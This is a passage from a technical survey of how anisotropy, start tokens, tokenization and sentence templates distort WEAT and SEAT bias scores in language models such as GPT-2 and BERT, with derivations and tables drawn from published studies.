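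*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* suggested that crowding is inherent in computing vectors from context, or at least a by-product of it. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) found a counterexample in CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches images with captions. CLIP's language model has GPT-2's architecture, but OpenAI trained it to give a caption a vector close to that of its image and far from those of other images. For words in sentences, the average cosine between their vectors stayed below 0.25 in every layer of CLIP but reached 0.96 in GPT-2's last layer. The five largest coordinates made up 39% of a vector's length in CLIP's last layer and more than 97% in GPT-2's. A model's architecture alone therefore isn't a safe guide to how crowded its vectors will be. Wolfe and Caliskan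 couldn't tell whether the images or the contrastive training made the difference.

### What a start token changes

Adding a start token moves *nurse* to second position, so it no longer gets the first-position state. The start token becomes the sink instead, and *nurse* puts weight a on the start token and 1 − a on itself. *Nurse* still has almost no context, since the only other token is the start token, which is the same for every word.

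Wolfe and Caliskan measured the effect on isolated words in GPT-2, with and without special tokens. They put a token on each side of the word, but causal masking prevents the second from affecting the word's vector, so the whole difference comes from the first. Four of their five tests compare cosines with human judgements of word pairs. The fifth, ValNorm, computes a single-category WEAT score for each word, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, and correlates the scores with human pleasantness ratings. Each figure is for the best layer.

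| Test | Without start token | With start token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RG65 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| ValNorm | 0.43 | 0.76 |

(For ValNorm without the start token, the paper's text gives 0.59 where its table has 0.43. The start token helps in both versions.)

Without a start token, the vectors contain almost no usable information about similarity, as expected if nearly all their cosines are above 0.99. Their scores on RG65 and WordSim-353 were highest in layer 1, just before the layers where Timkey and van Schijndel found first tokens to be almost identical. With the start token, both scores peaked in layers 7 to 9.

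Adding a start token takes almost no extra computation. On the four similarity tests, GPT-2 with a start token beat the context-averaged vectors Bommasani and colleagues made from 10,000 sentences, or about five per word, but not those made from 50,000 or more. The start token only partly fixes the problem, however. CLIP, whose software always adds one, scored 0.88 on RG65 with isolated words, twice GPT-2's score.

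Some of the poor reputation of isolated words in GPT-2 therefore comes from a software setting. LLaMA-2's software adds a start token by default, GPT-2's doesn't, and Qwen3-4B has no start token. A researcher who runs the same script on all three may be comparing second-position states from LLaMA-2 with first-position states from the other two. Studies of isolated words in decoders should report this setting, but not all do.

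### Words of several tokens

In a decoder, the causal-masking argument applies only to the first token, and so only to the first piece of a split word. Suppose a decoder's tokeniser splits *kitten* into *kit* and *ten*, as BERT's does. Without a start token, *kit* gets the first-position state, but *ten* draws on both *kit* and itself, so *kit* acts much like a start token for *ten*.

The vector for a split word therefore depends heavily on how its pieces are merged. If the state of *kit* is 300 times as long as that of *ten*, and the two are at right angles, their average points within 0.2 degrees of *kit*. Averaging the pieces would therefore give split words nearly the same direction as whole ones. Using only the last piece avoids this, but the word list then mixes first-position states for whole words with later-position states for split ones, so two words could end up far apart simply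 because one has more pieces. These effects are inferred from the findings on first tokens. Wolfe and Caliskan's VAST study did find that GPT-2 represents split words differently from whole ones, but it tested words in sentences.

A start token removes most of this difference because it takes the first position, which a piece of the word would otherwise occupy. BERT always includes one. Its pieces of a split word attend to one another in both directions, so *kitten*, which is split, has slightly more context than *nurse*, which is not, but only from within the word.

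### The missing space

GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so *nurse* has a leading space in "the nurse left" but not when it is the whole input. The two forms have different vocabulary entries with different starting vectors, and a word that is one token with the space may be several without it. BERT's tokenizer separates words at spaces before looking them up, so it doesn't have this problem.

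A word without a leading space appears mostly at the start of a text or line, after an opening quotation mark or bracket, and inside longer words and computer code. Its starting vector reflects those uses. Someone who types a bare word into GPT-2 may therefore be testing a vector learned from a different and smaller sample of the word's occurrences.

Adding a space before the word gives the common token but puts it in first position, where it hardly ever occurs in training. Without the space, the word gets an uncommon token that is plausible in that position. Placing a start token or other text before the word avoids this trade-off. The space also affects how many tokens the word is split into. In the VAST study, Wolfe and Caliskan note that more than 90% of the words in WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 are single tokens in GPT-2, but this share can change if the words are entered without leading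 spaces.

How much the space matters for a bias score is unknown.

### Cosines measured on isolated words

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* measured the similarity of isolated words in decoders. The researchers fed in about 80,000 words from WordNet, a dictionary database, one at a time. They took the last layer's hidden state, averaged it across the pieces of any split word, and computed the cosine for all 6.4 billion pairs. Random pairs had higher cosines in LLaMA, OpenELM and OpenAI's ADA-002 than in word2vec, GloVe or the other older models. In OpenELM and ADA-002, the cosines also did not separate related pairs well from unrelated ones.

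That result is consistent with the account above, but it doesn't show that feeding the words in alone caused the crowding. Vectors from decoders are also crowded when the words are in sentences, and the study has no matching figures for random pairs of such words. It also used only the last layer, whereas first tokens in GPT-2 converged in layers 2 to 11. The researchers themselves suggest that training on huge and varied datasets makes the models over-generalise.

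In a second experiment in the same study, the researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sets of sentences containing each of 1,200 words. They measured the angle between a word's vectors in different sentences, and the angle between its isolated-word vector and its vectors in the sentences. The table gives the average angles in degrees for sets that paraphrase one sentence and sets that use the word in different senses.

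| Model | Paraphrases: between sentences | Paraphrases: alone and in a sentence | Different senses: between sentences | Different senses: alone and in a sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBERT | 26.1 | 45.1 | 46.3 | 56.4 |
| SimCSE | 25.0 | 48.0 | 54.6 | 58.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40.6 | 73.4 | 59.5 | 88.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 39.2 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 79.0 |
| Mistral | 37.5 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 71.1 |
| OLMo | 43.2 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 67.9 |
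| OpenELM | 28.4 | 67.1 | 51.1 | 71.1 |

A vector that captured a word's general meaning should lie among the word's vectors from sentences, closer to them than they are to one another. In all seven models (the sentence encoders SBERT and SimCSE, and five decoders), the isolated-word vector lies further from the sentence vectors than they do from one another, even when the sentences use the word in different senses. In LLaMA2-7B it is almost at right angles to them. The researchers count a large angle as a strength because it shows that the model adapts a word's vector to its context, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use the isolated-word vector to represent the word.

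The cause of the large angles is less clear. The study doesn't report whether the inputs included a start token, which LLaMA's software adds by default. Without one, the isolated words would have first-position states but most of the words in sentences wouldn't, which could account for much of the gap in the decoders. A missing start token can't be the whole explanation, because SBERT and SimCSE aren't decoders and show the same kind of gap. Their gap for paraphrases is even larger than OLMo's.

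## How does an atypical vector change a bias score?

When every word on a list has almost the same vector, the raw associations shrink towards zero, but the WEAT effect size usually doesn't. The effect size divides the difference between the two target groups' mean associations by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words, and a component that all the words share shrinks both. The effect size changes when the distortion varies from word to word, especially when it varies between the groups being compared.

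### What a shared component does to the cosine

Suppose every word on the lists has a vector c + u, where c is the same for all the words and u is the word's own, much shorter part. The shared part c is like the state that GPT-2 computes for almost any first token. The component of u along c makes the vector slightly longer or shorter, which hardly affects the cosine. Differences in cosine come mainly from p, the component of u at right angles to c.

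The angle between two such vectors is about |p₁ − p₂| / |c|, and the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2. So:

cos(c + u₁, c + u₂) ≈ 1 − |p₁ − p₂|² / (2|c|²)

To get the association of a target word x, average this over the attribute words in A, do the same for B, and subtract. The 1s cancel, and so does the squared length of x's own part, which leaves:

s(x, A, B) ≈ [pₓ · (mean of p over A − mean of p over B) + k] / |c|²

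The constant k is half the difference between the average squared length of p in B and in A. It is the same for every target word.

Doubling the length of c therefore reduces every association to about a quarter of its size. The effect size doesn't change, because it is the difference between two averages of s, divided by the standard deviation of s. The constant k drops out of both, and |c|² divides both, so it cancels. The result of the permutation test doesn't change either, since the test statistic shrinks by the same factor for every possible division of the target words.

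If all the own parts have the same length L and are perpendicular to c, no approximation is needed, whatever the length of c. Each new cosine is (|c|² + u₁ · u₂) / (|c|² + L²), so every association is multiplied by the same positive number. The appendix to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves that this does not change standardised scores.

The same study gives an exact formula that explains why the associations shrink with the square of |c|:

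s(x, A, B) = cos(x, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

Here â and b̂ are the averages of the attribute vectors in A and B, after each vector is scaled to length 1. A long shared component c pulls â and b̂ together and turns x away from the direction that separates them. Each factor shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to |c|.

Raw associations from two models are therefore comparable only if the gap |â − b̂| is similar in both. The study lists gaps for ten models, from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet. But two averages of length-1 vectors can't be more than 2 apart, so the study probably computed the gaps from unscaled vectors, in which case they partly reflect the vectors' lengths.

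### Checking the result with numbers

Suppose one target word and one attribute word are at (1, 0), and another of each is at (0, 1). The first target has a cosine of 1 with the first attribute and 0 with the second, so its association is 1. The second target's association is −1. If all four words gain a third coordinate of 10, the cosine between (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) is 100/101, so the associations shrink to 0.0099 and −0.0099, but the effect size remains 2.

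This example shows the shrinkage but cannot properly test the effect size, which can only be 2 or −2 with one target word per side. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* reports a case from real static embeddings in which, with *womanly* and *manly* as the attributes, the associations of *dog* and *cat* differed by only 0.001 and the effect size was still 2.

A better test needs at least two words per group, so this one uses the eight invented vectors from the earlier WEAT example (*algebra* and *geometry* against *poetry* and *dance*). They all have length 1, so adding a third coordinate of 10 to each vector changes every cosine from c to (100 + c) / 101. The association of *algebra* with the male words falls from 0.816 to 0.0081, and the other associations fall by the same factor. The effect size stays at 0.96 and p stays at 1/6.

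Many current models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values just below 1 are 0.0039 apart. Rounding the cosines to that format would erase much of the pattern because the differences between them are so small.

A third coordinate of 10 is realistic for isolated words in GPT-2. If the own parts of random words are at right angles to one another on average, c is √(r / (1 − r)) times as long as u, where r is the average cosine. For GPT-2's first tokens, the average cosine is above 0.99 in most layers, so the ratio is at least 10. For words in running text, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.506 in the BERT layer where it was highest, which gives a ratio of only about 1. The approximation for a long c is poor in that layer, although the exact result for equal lengths still holds.

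### What does move the effect size

The table starts from the eight vectors with the third coordinate of 10 and makes one further change at a time.

| Further change | Effect size |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.96 |
| Own part of *geometry* moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) | 1.38 |
| Own part of *geometry* doubles in length | 0.73 |
| Own part of *algebra* doubles in length | 1.09 |
| All four target words shift by (0.3, −0.3) | 0.96 |
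| Only *poetry* and *dance* shift by (0.3, −0.3) | −0.27 |

The first change introduces an error in a single word, *geometry*. The error moves the word's vector by less than 3% of its length but raises the effect size by nearly half. An error that is small relative to the whole vector can still be large relative to the small part that distinguishes one word from another.

On longer lists, independent errors in the target words tend to average out of the numerator, but they still add to the standard deviation, so they pull the effect size towards zero. If the errors add as much variance to the associations as the real differences do, the effect size falls by a factor of about 1.4. An error in an attribute word is harder to average out. It changes every target word's score at once, so adding more target words doesn't help.

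Unequal lengths also affect the score, because the shared coordinate makes cosine depend on the length of a word's own part. Doubling the own part of *geometry* turns the whole vector further from c, which gives the word more weight in the score. Without the shared coordinate, it would change nothing, since cosine normally ignores length. Cutting the third coordinate of *geometry* from 10 to 5 has the same effect as doubling its own part, because (0.6, 0.8, 5) and (1.2, 1.6, 10) point the same way. A model that gives some words less of the shared component than others therefore changes the effect size.

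Unequal lengths are a bigger problem for the single-category WEAT, which has no second target set to subtract, so the constant k stays in the score. Suppose the male attribute words have own parts of length 1 and the female ones have own parts of length 2. A target at (0, 0, 10), which has no own part, has an association of 0.014 with the male words, more than *algebra* has in the example. It is closer to the male words only because the female words' longer own parts lower their cosine with it.

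### Uniform and group-specific distortion

The last two rows of the table use the same shift, about 4% of a vector's length. Shifting all the target words raises every association by nearly the same amount, so the difference between the groups remains, but shifting only *poetry* and *dance* reverses the sign of the bias score.

A shift g that affects only the target words in Y changes the numerator of the effect size by about −g · (mean of p over A − mean of p over B) / |c|². To a first approximation, such a shift therefore distorts the score only to the extent that it points along the difference between the attribute sets' means. This could easily happen if one cause affects both target and attribute words, for example if one group's names and the unpleasant words are both rarer than the words they are compared with.

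Atypical vectors are an obvious risk in tests that use names. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, compared 7,469 relatively common first names with reliable demographic data. Of the White-associated names, 47.2% were a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, compared with 17.6% of the Black-associated names. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, had found a similar imbalance in BERT's tokenizer.

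Word frequency can distort association scores differently for different groups, even in static embeddings. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proves that in word2vec, under idealised conditions, a word with no gender association in the training text gets a WEAT association of zero only if the male and female attribute words are equally frequent. Frequent words have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Pairs such as *man* and *woman* are usually similar enough in frequency, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

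Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled the words of the training text at random, which destroys any real association. Skip-gram (word2vec) and GloVe still tended to give frequent words a male bias, and GloVe tended to give rare words a female one. This is strong evidence that frequency alone can create a bias score.

The shared component in real models isn't uniform either. In XLNet's last layer, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate that averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Cosine similarities computed without that coordinate explained less than 3% of the variation in the original similarities, so its value must differ enough between words to determine which ones look similar.

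*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* likewise argues that crowding changes the effect size only if it distorts the word sets unevenly. Its correction raised some effect sizes and lowered others, which suggests that the distortion was uneven. This evidence is indirect, though, because the correction rescales every direction in the vector space rather than only removing a shared component.

### Evidence from two bias measures

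Bias scores that Bommasani and colleagues published in 2020 offer a way to check the first half of the derivation, the shrinking of raw differences. They computed 3,542 scores, one for every valid combination of model, layer, social attribute, bias definition and target word list. Two of their definitions, both adapted from earlier studies, respond to a shared component in opposite ways:

- mean-cosine score = mean over target words w of |mean over groups of the mean of cos(w, a) over the group's words a|
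- cosine-difference score = mean over target words w of |cos(w, m₁) − cos(w, m₂)|, where m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the two groups' words

The mean-cosine score does not subtract one group from another. A profession equally close to the male and female words can get a high score, so the measure responds mainly to how close together the vectors are. If the derivation is right, a long c should push this score towards 1 and the cosine-difference score towards 0.

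The published tables fit that prediction. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, have the four highest scores in every mean-cosine column and the four lowest in every cosine-difference column. This holds for gender and religion, with both professions and adjectives as targets. For race, which has three groups, the tables give only the mean-cosine score. Bommasani and colleagues took this as a sign that bias measures are "dramatically inconsistent", and crowding explains a good part of the inconsistency.

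The derivation also implies that the cosine-difference score and 1 minus the mean-cosine score should both shrink with |c|², so dividing one by the other should remove most of the effect of crowding. The "adjusted" columns in the table show this ratio for the professions, calculated here from the published scores.

| Model (layers) | Gender: mean cosine | Gender: difference | Gender: adjusted | Religion: mean cosine | Religion: difference | Religion: adjusted |
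| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 0.216 | 0.068 | 0.086 | 0.140 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| GloVe | 0.156 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| BERT (12) | 0.316 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.296 | 0.060 | 0.086 |
| BERT (24) | 0.228 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.232 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 (12) | 0.743 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.776 | 0.015 | 0.068 |
| GPT-2 (24) | 0.902 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.908 | 0.008 | 0.082 |
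| RoBERTa (12) | 0.855 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.844 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| RoBERTa (24) | 0.783 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.764 | 0.014 | 0.061 |
| XLNet (12) | 0.340 | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.318 | 0.052 | 0.077 |
| XLNet (24) | 0.373 | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.368 | 0.051 | 0.080 |
| DistilBERT (6) | 0.319 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.311 | 0.044 | 0.063 |

Among the nine contextualised models, the highest cosine-difference score for gender is 16 times the lowest before the adjustment and 2.6 times the lowest after it. For religion, the ratio falls from 8 to 1.7, and the larger GPT-2 goes from the lowest score of all eleven models to the second highest. Its low unadjusted religion score therefore seems to be mostly a product of crowding. For gender, the two GPT-2 models still have the lowest scores after the adjustment, so they may really encode weaker gender associations, or their vectors may contain less information about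 gender.

The adjustment is rough because it assumes a uniform shared component. Noise also tends to raise the cosine-difference score, because taking absolute values stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. In addition, the profession list includes *actress*, *policeman* and *dad*, which are gendered by definition rather than by stereotype.

Scores also vary between layers. In the 12-layer BERT, the mean-cosine score for gender rises steadily until the second-to-last layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel found the most crowding, and then dips. The cosine-difference score stays roughly flat. For religion, the mean-cosine score rises from layer 2 to layer 8, while a third measure, based on Euclidean (straight-line) distance, falls. A researcher could report that religious bias grows or shrinks with depth, depending on the measure.

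Another result suggests that the component shared by GPT-2's vectors, c, varies in size from word to word. It comes from a measure that takes the differences between paired words such as *man* and *woman*, finds the main direction in which those differences vary, and averages the absolute cosine between that direction and each profession's vector. If c were the same in every word, subtracting one vector from the other would cancel it, and the score should be small. The score was 0.69 in the larger GPT-2 and 0.05 in the larger RoBERTa. Since nearly all GPT-2 vectors point along c, the "gender direction" must too, which means the paired words differ greatly in how much of c they contain.

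The other result is the Euclidean score for gender in the smaller GPT-2, which was 2.1 with lists of 20 male and 20 female words but 25.9 with ten word pairs. In word2vec, the same switch raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.18. A likely cause is that a few words in the pairs have extremely long vectors. The pairs include *she*/*he* and *mary*/*john*, words that often open a sentence, where GPT-2 computes its unusual first-position state. This is a guess, because Bommasani and colleagues don't report the lengths of individual vectors.

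The tables support the account of how crowding affects a bias measure, but they cover only context-averaged vectors taken from about a quarter of the way through each model. They also don't include WEAT effect sizes, so they can't be used to check whether crowding changes the effect size.

### Effect sizes from isolated words

In *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*, Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021) fed single words to BERT, ELMo, GPT and GPT-2, ran the ten standard WEAT tests, and compared the results with those from static embeddings. The effect sizes below are absolute values, computed using cosine and averaged across the ten tests.

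| Model | Average effect size | Significant tests out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 1.39 | 9 |
| word2vec | 1.13 | 7 |
| BERT | 0.74 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 3 |
| ELMo | 0.64 | 3 |
| GPT | 0.61 | 2 |

Azarpanah and Farhadloo conclude that contextualised models are less biased than static embeddings. They preferred isolated words because every model then receives the same input, and they argue that short templates add no real context. But the same input can still produce worse vectors in some models than in others. Random error in the vectors would lower the effect size, though a component shared equally by all of them would not, so the lower scores could reflect either weaker bias or worse vectors. The study didn't test the same words in real sentences, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

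Taking absolute values also makes weak results look stronger, because positive and negative scores no longer cancel out. With word lists of the usual sizes, randomly assigning the target words to groups would give an average absolute score of about 0.34. The contextualised models score above that, so something in their vectors separates the groups.

A significant difference in a bias test may not come from bias. When Azarpanah and Farhadloo used Euclidean distance, most models showed a significant difference in the tests that compare European-American with African-American names, but no contextualised model showed one for mathematics versus arts. Racial bias would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in how tokenizers split the two groups of names. The name tests also have longer lists, which makes a given effect easier to detect. The signs of the effect sizes would have helped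 somewhat to distinguish bias from a tokenizer effect, since a stereotype predicts a direction and a tokenizer effect could go either way, but the study took absolute values, which removed the signs.

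## Do neutral sentence templates solve the problem?

Azarpanah and Farhadloo kept to isolated words partly because they thought short templates add no real context. Other researchers have used templates such as "This is a nurse." as a simple fix, since they give the model at least some other words to combine with *nurse*. Templates do help in some cases, but the bias score then depends on which sentence the tester chooses and which of its vectors they read. Either choice can reverse the score's sign.

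### How SEAT builds its sentences

May, Wang and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. They put each word from the WEAT lists into several short sentences, then applied WEAT's formulas unchanged to the sentences' vectors instead of the words' vectors.

They call the sentences "semantically bleached", meaning that they add little to the meaning of the inserted word. In the test that compares European-American and African-American names, each name goes into eight of them:

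- "This is Adam.", "That is Adam.", "There is Adam." and "Here is Adam."
- "Adam is here.", "Adam is there." and "Adam is a person."
- "The person's name is Adam."

The pleasant and unpleasant words get sentences that suit their grammar, such as "There is love.", "They are evil." and "That can kill."

May and colleagues wanted to measure what a model associates with a word itself, separately from its usual contexts. For example, if training texts often mention nurses alongside *she*, a real sentence about a nurse may also contain *she*, which can directly affect the vector for *nurse*. The template "This is a nurse." avoids that direct effect because it contains no gendered pronoun.

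Sentences also allow tests that single words don't. One tests for the "double bind", in which people judge a woman less likable than a man if she clearly succeeds in a typically male job, and less competent if her success is uncertain. The competence test uses "unbleached" sentences such as "Amy is an engineer." and "The engineer is competent.", with bleached versions as a control.

### Which vector represents the sentence

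WEAT needs one vector per item, but most of the encoders that May and colleagues tested produce one per token. The researchers reduced these to a single vector using each encoder's usual method.

| Encoder | Vector used for the sentence |
| --- | --- |
| CBoW | average of the words' GloVe vectors |
| InferSent | largest value in each coordinate across the tokens |
| GenSen | last hidden state |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | the encoder's single output vector |
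| ELMo | average over the tokens, summed over the layers |
| GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2) | last word's hidden state in the top layer |
| BERT (large) | start token's hidden state in the top layer |

None of these sentence vectors is just the hidden state of the inserted word. In CBoW, *this* and *is* make up two thirds of the average for "This is Adam." In BERT, the start token's vector contains only what attention has brought in from *Adam* and the rest of the sentence. GPT uses the vector of the last word, which is *Adam* in "This is Adam." but *here* in "Adam is here.", so sentences about the same name can give vectors for different words.

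### What the seven encoders showed

The table gives effect sizes for three tests and four of the encoders. An asterisk marks results significant at the 0.01 level before correction for multiple tests.

| Test | Input | CBoW | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | word | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | sentences | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
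| European-American and African-American names, pleasant and unpleasant | word | 1.41* | −0.40 | 0.60* | −0.11 |
| | sentences | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | word | 1.81* | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | sentences | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The flowers test is the best evidence that templates help. Most people find flowers more pleasant than insects, so a working test should detect that association. The test found no significant association in any of the three contextualised encoders when it used isolated words, but found one in all three, with larger effect sizes, when it used template sentences.

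The name tests don't show the same improvement, and on the career test BERT's score fell from 0.21 to 0.08. BERT's effect size on the competence part of the double bind was −0.81 for bare words, 0.39 for bleached sentences and 1.17 for the engineer sentences, and only the last was significant.

May and colleagues found two patterns that made them doubt the test. The first came from comparing mathematics with arts, and science with arts, using male and female words as attributes. The two tests have lists of the same length and concern nearly the same stereotype, so they should give similar p-values. On the sentence versions, only CBoW's agreed:

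| Encoder | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBoW | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| BERT | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

The other pattern came from three tests of European-American and African-American names that use progressively shorter lists. Shorter lists make an effect harder to detect, so the p-values should rise from one test to the next. CBoW's rose from 0.00001 to 0.01 on sentences, but ELMo's fell from 0.95 to 0.45 to 0.08 on words and from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001 on sentences.

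The test is one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means the association is the opposite of the stereotype, and ELMo's effect size on the first test was indeed negative. With sentences, ELMo appears to have opposite racial biases on the long and short lists. May and colleagues concluded that the names on a list, or the pleasant words, don't form a single coherent concept in these encoders, so they don't expect a SEAT result to apply to other words for the same group.

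### More sentences, smaller p-values

Across all the tests, bleached sentences tended to give more significant results than bare words, but smaller effect sizes. That combination sounds odd, but it follows from the number of items. If there are n items on each side and the labels X and Y are arbitrary, reshuffling the items gives effect sizes with a standard deviation of √(2/n). To be significant at 0.01 in a one-sided test, an effect size therefore has to exceed about:

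2.33 × √(2/n)

The double-bind tests use eight male and eight female names, so with bare names n is 8 and the threshold is 1.16. With eight sentences per name, n is 64 and the threshold drops to 0.41. The engineer tests use one sentence per name, so their threshold is also 1.16. This rule correctly predicts which of the 42 published double-bind results (two tests, three versions, seven encoders) were significant. For example, CBoW's score for competence fell from 1.62 to 0.79 when sentences replaced bare names, but relative to the threshold it rose, from about 1.4 times to about 1.9 times.

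The lower threshold isn't really justified. Eight sentences about Amy all depend on the same name, so they aren't eight independent pieces of evidence about how an encoder represents women's names. SEAT's permutation test treats them as independent, which makes the p-values too small for any claim about names in general. A fairer test would first average the associations of each name's sentences and then reshuffle the names.

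The smaller effect sizes probably have a related cause. An encoder gives "This is Amy." and "Amy is a person." different vectors with different associations. This variation adds to the standard deviation in the denominator of the effect size but not to the difference between the groups.

### Reading the word's own position

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept SEAT's sentences but took the hidden state of the inserted word instead of the sentence vector. They tested ELMo, GPT, two sizes of BERT and two sizes of GPT-2. In the smaller BERT, the change turned several negative scores positive:

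| Test | Bare word | Sentence, start token | Sentence, word's own position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male and female names, career and family | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| Science and arts, male and female terms | −0.23 | 0.11 | 1.02 |
| Double bind, likable (bleached) | −1.37 | −0.66 | 0.64 |

Across the six models, 93 combinations of model and test gave a significant result with at least one of the two sentence-based vectors. Of these, 34 were significant only at the word's own position, 24 only with the sentence vector, and 35 with both. In GPT, the test of male and female names against stereotyped occupations gave a significant 1.74 with the sentence vector but 0.10 at the word's own position. Tan and Celis recommend using both vectors. Their results don't establish which is more accurate, because nobody knows the true amount of bias in these models, and a method that finds more significant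 associations may produce more false ones.

In GPT and GPT-2, using the vector at the word's own position also brings back the isolated-word problem. Because of causal masking, the name in "Adam is here." has the same hidden state as if *Adam* were the whole input. Three of SEAT's eight name sentences begin with the name, so three eighths of the vectors for one-token names are isolated-word vectors unless the software adds a start token. A template for a decoder should therefore put the word after some other text. This matters less in BERT, where the start token always comes first.

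The same sentences can also produce different scores in different studies. Tan and Celis built on May and colleagues' code, and on the tests the two papers share, their sentence scores for CBoW and ELMo match almost exactly. But for the same large version of BERT, the sentence test of racial names gave 0.05 in one study and 1.04 in the other. GPT's score on the career test was 0.35 in one and 1.04 in the other. The cause could be a difference in how the two teams loaded the models or split the text into tokens, though Tan and Celis don't discuss it. A SEAT score for BERT may therefore be unreliable if it comes from a single implementation.

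### Are the sentences natural enough?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that templates, like isolated words, are unlike training text, because models learn from meaningful sentences and bleached sentences are not typical of those. SEAT's sentences also rely heavily on words like *this* and *here*, whose meaning depends on the situation, and are hard to adapt to some parts of speech, especially verbs.

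How serious this problem is depends on the sentence. "This is Adam." is ordinary English, and a model trained on a large collection of text has probably processed many sentences like it. "Caresses are things.", also in SEAT, is much stranger. Templates for verbs include "This will *word*.", which works for *kill* but not for *marry* or *believe*, whose subjects are normally people.

The templates also give parts of speech unequal weight. In SEAT's published examples, the noun *caress* gets 14 sentences and the adjective *soft* gets three. SEAT averages over sentences, so if a list mixes countable nouns with adjectives, each noun can count several times as much as each adjective. Averaging each word's sentences first would fix this too.

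A template is still less unusual than a bare word, and it appears to give better vectors. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's ten-model comparison, adding context improved the predictions of word properties even when the context was only a template. Templates are also easy to produce, since they need no text collection. Because the template is the same for every word, any difference between the vectors for *nurse* and *engineer* must come from the words, whereas real sentences also differ in topic, length and style. For a test that compares groups of words, this control is probably worth some unnaturalness, as long as the choice of template doesn't determine the result.

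### How neutral are the neutral templates?

May and colleagues offered two explanations for their erratic results. The templates may be less neutral than they look, because small differences in how common each one is and how it interacts with the inserted word could affect the vectors. Alternatively, cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity for these encoders, which would also explain the odd results on bare words.

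Delobelle and colleagues tested the first explanation with nine bleached templates and two unbleached ones. They left a gap where the word would go and compared the probabilities with which the model would fill it. If a template is neutral, the probabilities should be about the same as in "This is the ___". They measured the difference with relative entropy:

D = sum over words w of P(w in template i) × ln[P(w in template i) / P(w in "This is the ___")]

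D is 0 if the probabilities are identical. It was calculated once over the whole vocabulary and once over a list of gendered words. The table shows seven of the templates. The fourth has a second gap, which the model's mask token fills.

| Template | All words | Gendered words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "That is the ___" | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "The ___ is here." | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| "The ___ is a person." | 2.35 | 0.17 |
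| "The ___ is a (second gap)." | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| "Here is the ___" | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| "The ___ is an engineer." | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills." | 5.02 | 0.72 |

By this measure, most of the bleached templates are close to neutral about gender. The exception is the one with the second gap, which shifts the gendered words slightly more than the nurse sentence does.

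The bias scores agreed much less well. Delobelle and colleagues scored their 20 random subsets of professions with each template, using the start token's vector, and correlated the scores between templates. Correlations between bleached templates were often very weak and sometimes negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there.", which contain the same words, produced scores with a slight negative correlation.

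Some of that weakness may come from the design. The subsets are random draws from the same lists of professions, so their true levels of bias may differ little, in which case even two good measures would correlate poorly. But scores taken from the word's own position agreed better across templates than scores taken from the start token. The subsets were no more varied in that comparison, so the start token must account for part of the disagreement. For gender, at least, the choice of vector seems to matter more than any hidden meaning in a phrase like "That is the".

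Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tested whether newer models can represent neutrality by applying a WEAT-style test to 19 text-embedding models. The test placed each occupation in the template "I want to find information about a person. This person's profession is *word*." and counted how many occupations lay closer to words for their stereotypical gender than to words for the other gender. Models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark of embedding quality tended to show more bias.

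Uriot then added a third sentence, which was "This person is a woman," "This person is a man" or "This person's gender is unknown." The models generally reflected a stated gender, though several did so poorly in some contexts. They failed to represent the neutral statement as neutral. If a model can't use an explicit statement that the gender is unknown, a tester shouldn't assume that a sentence is neutral for the model just because it is neutral for a reader.

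### What happens when someone rewords a template

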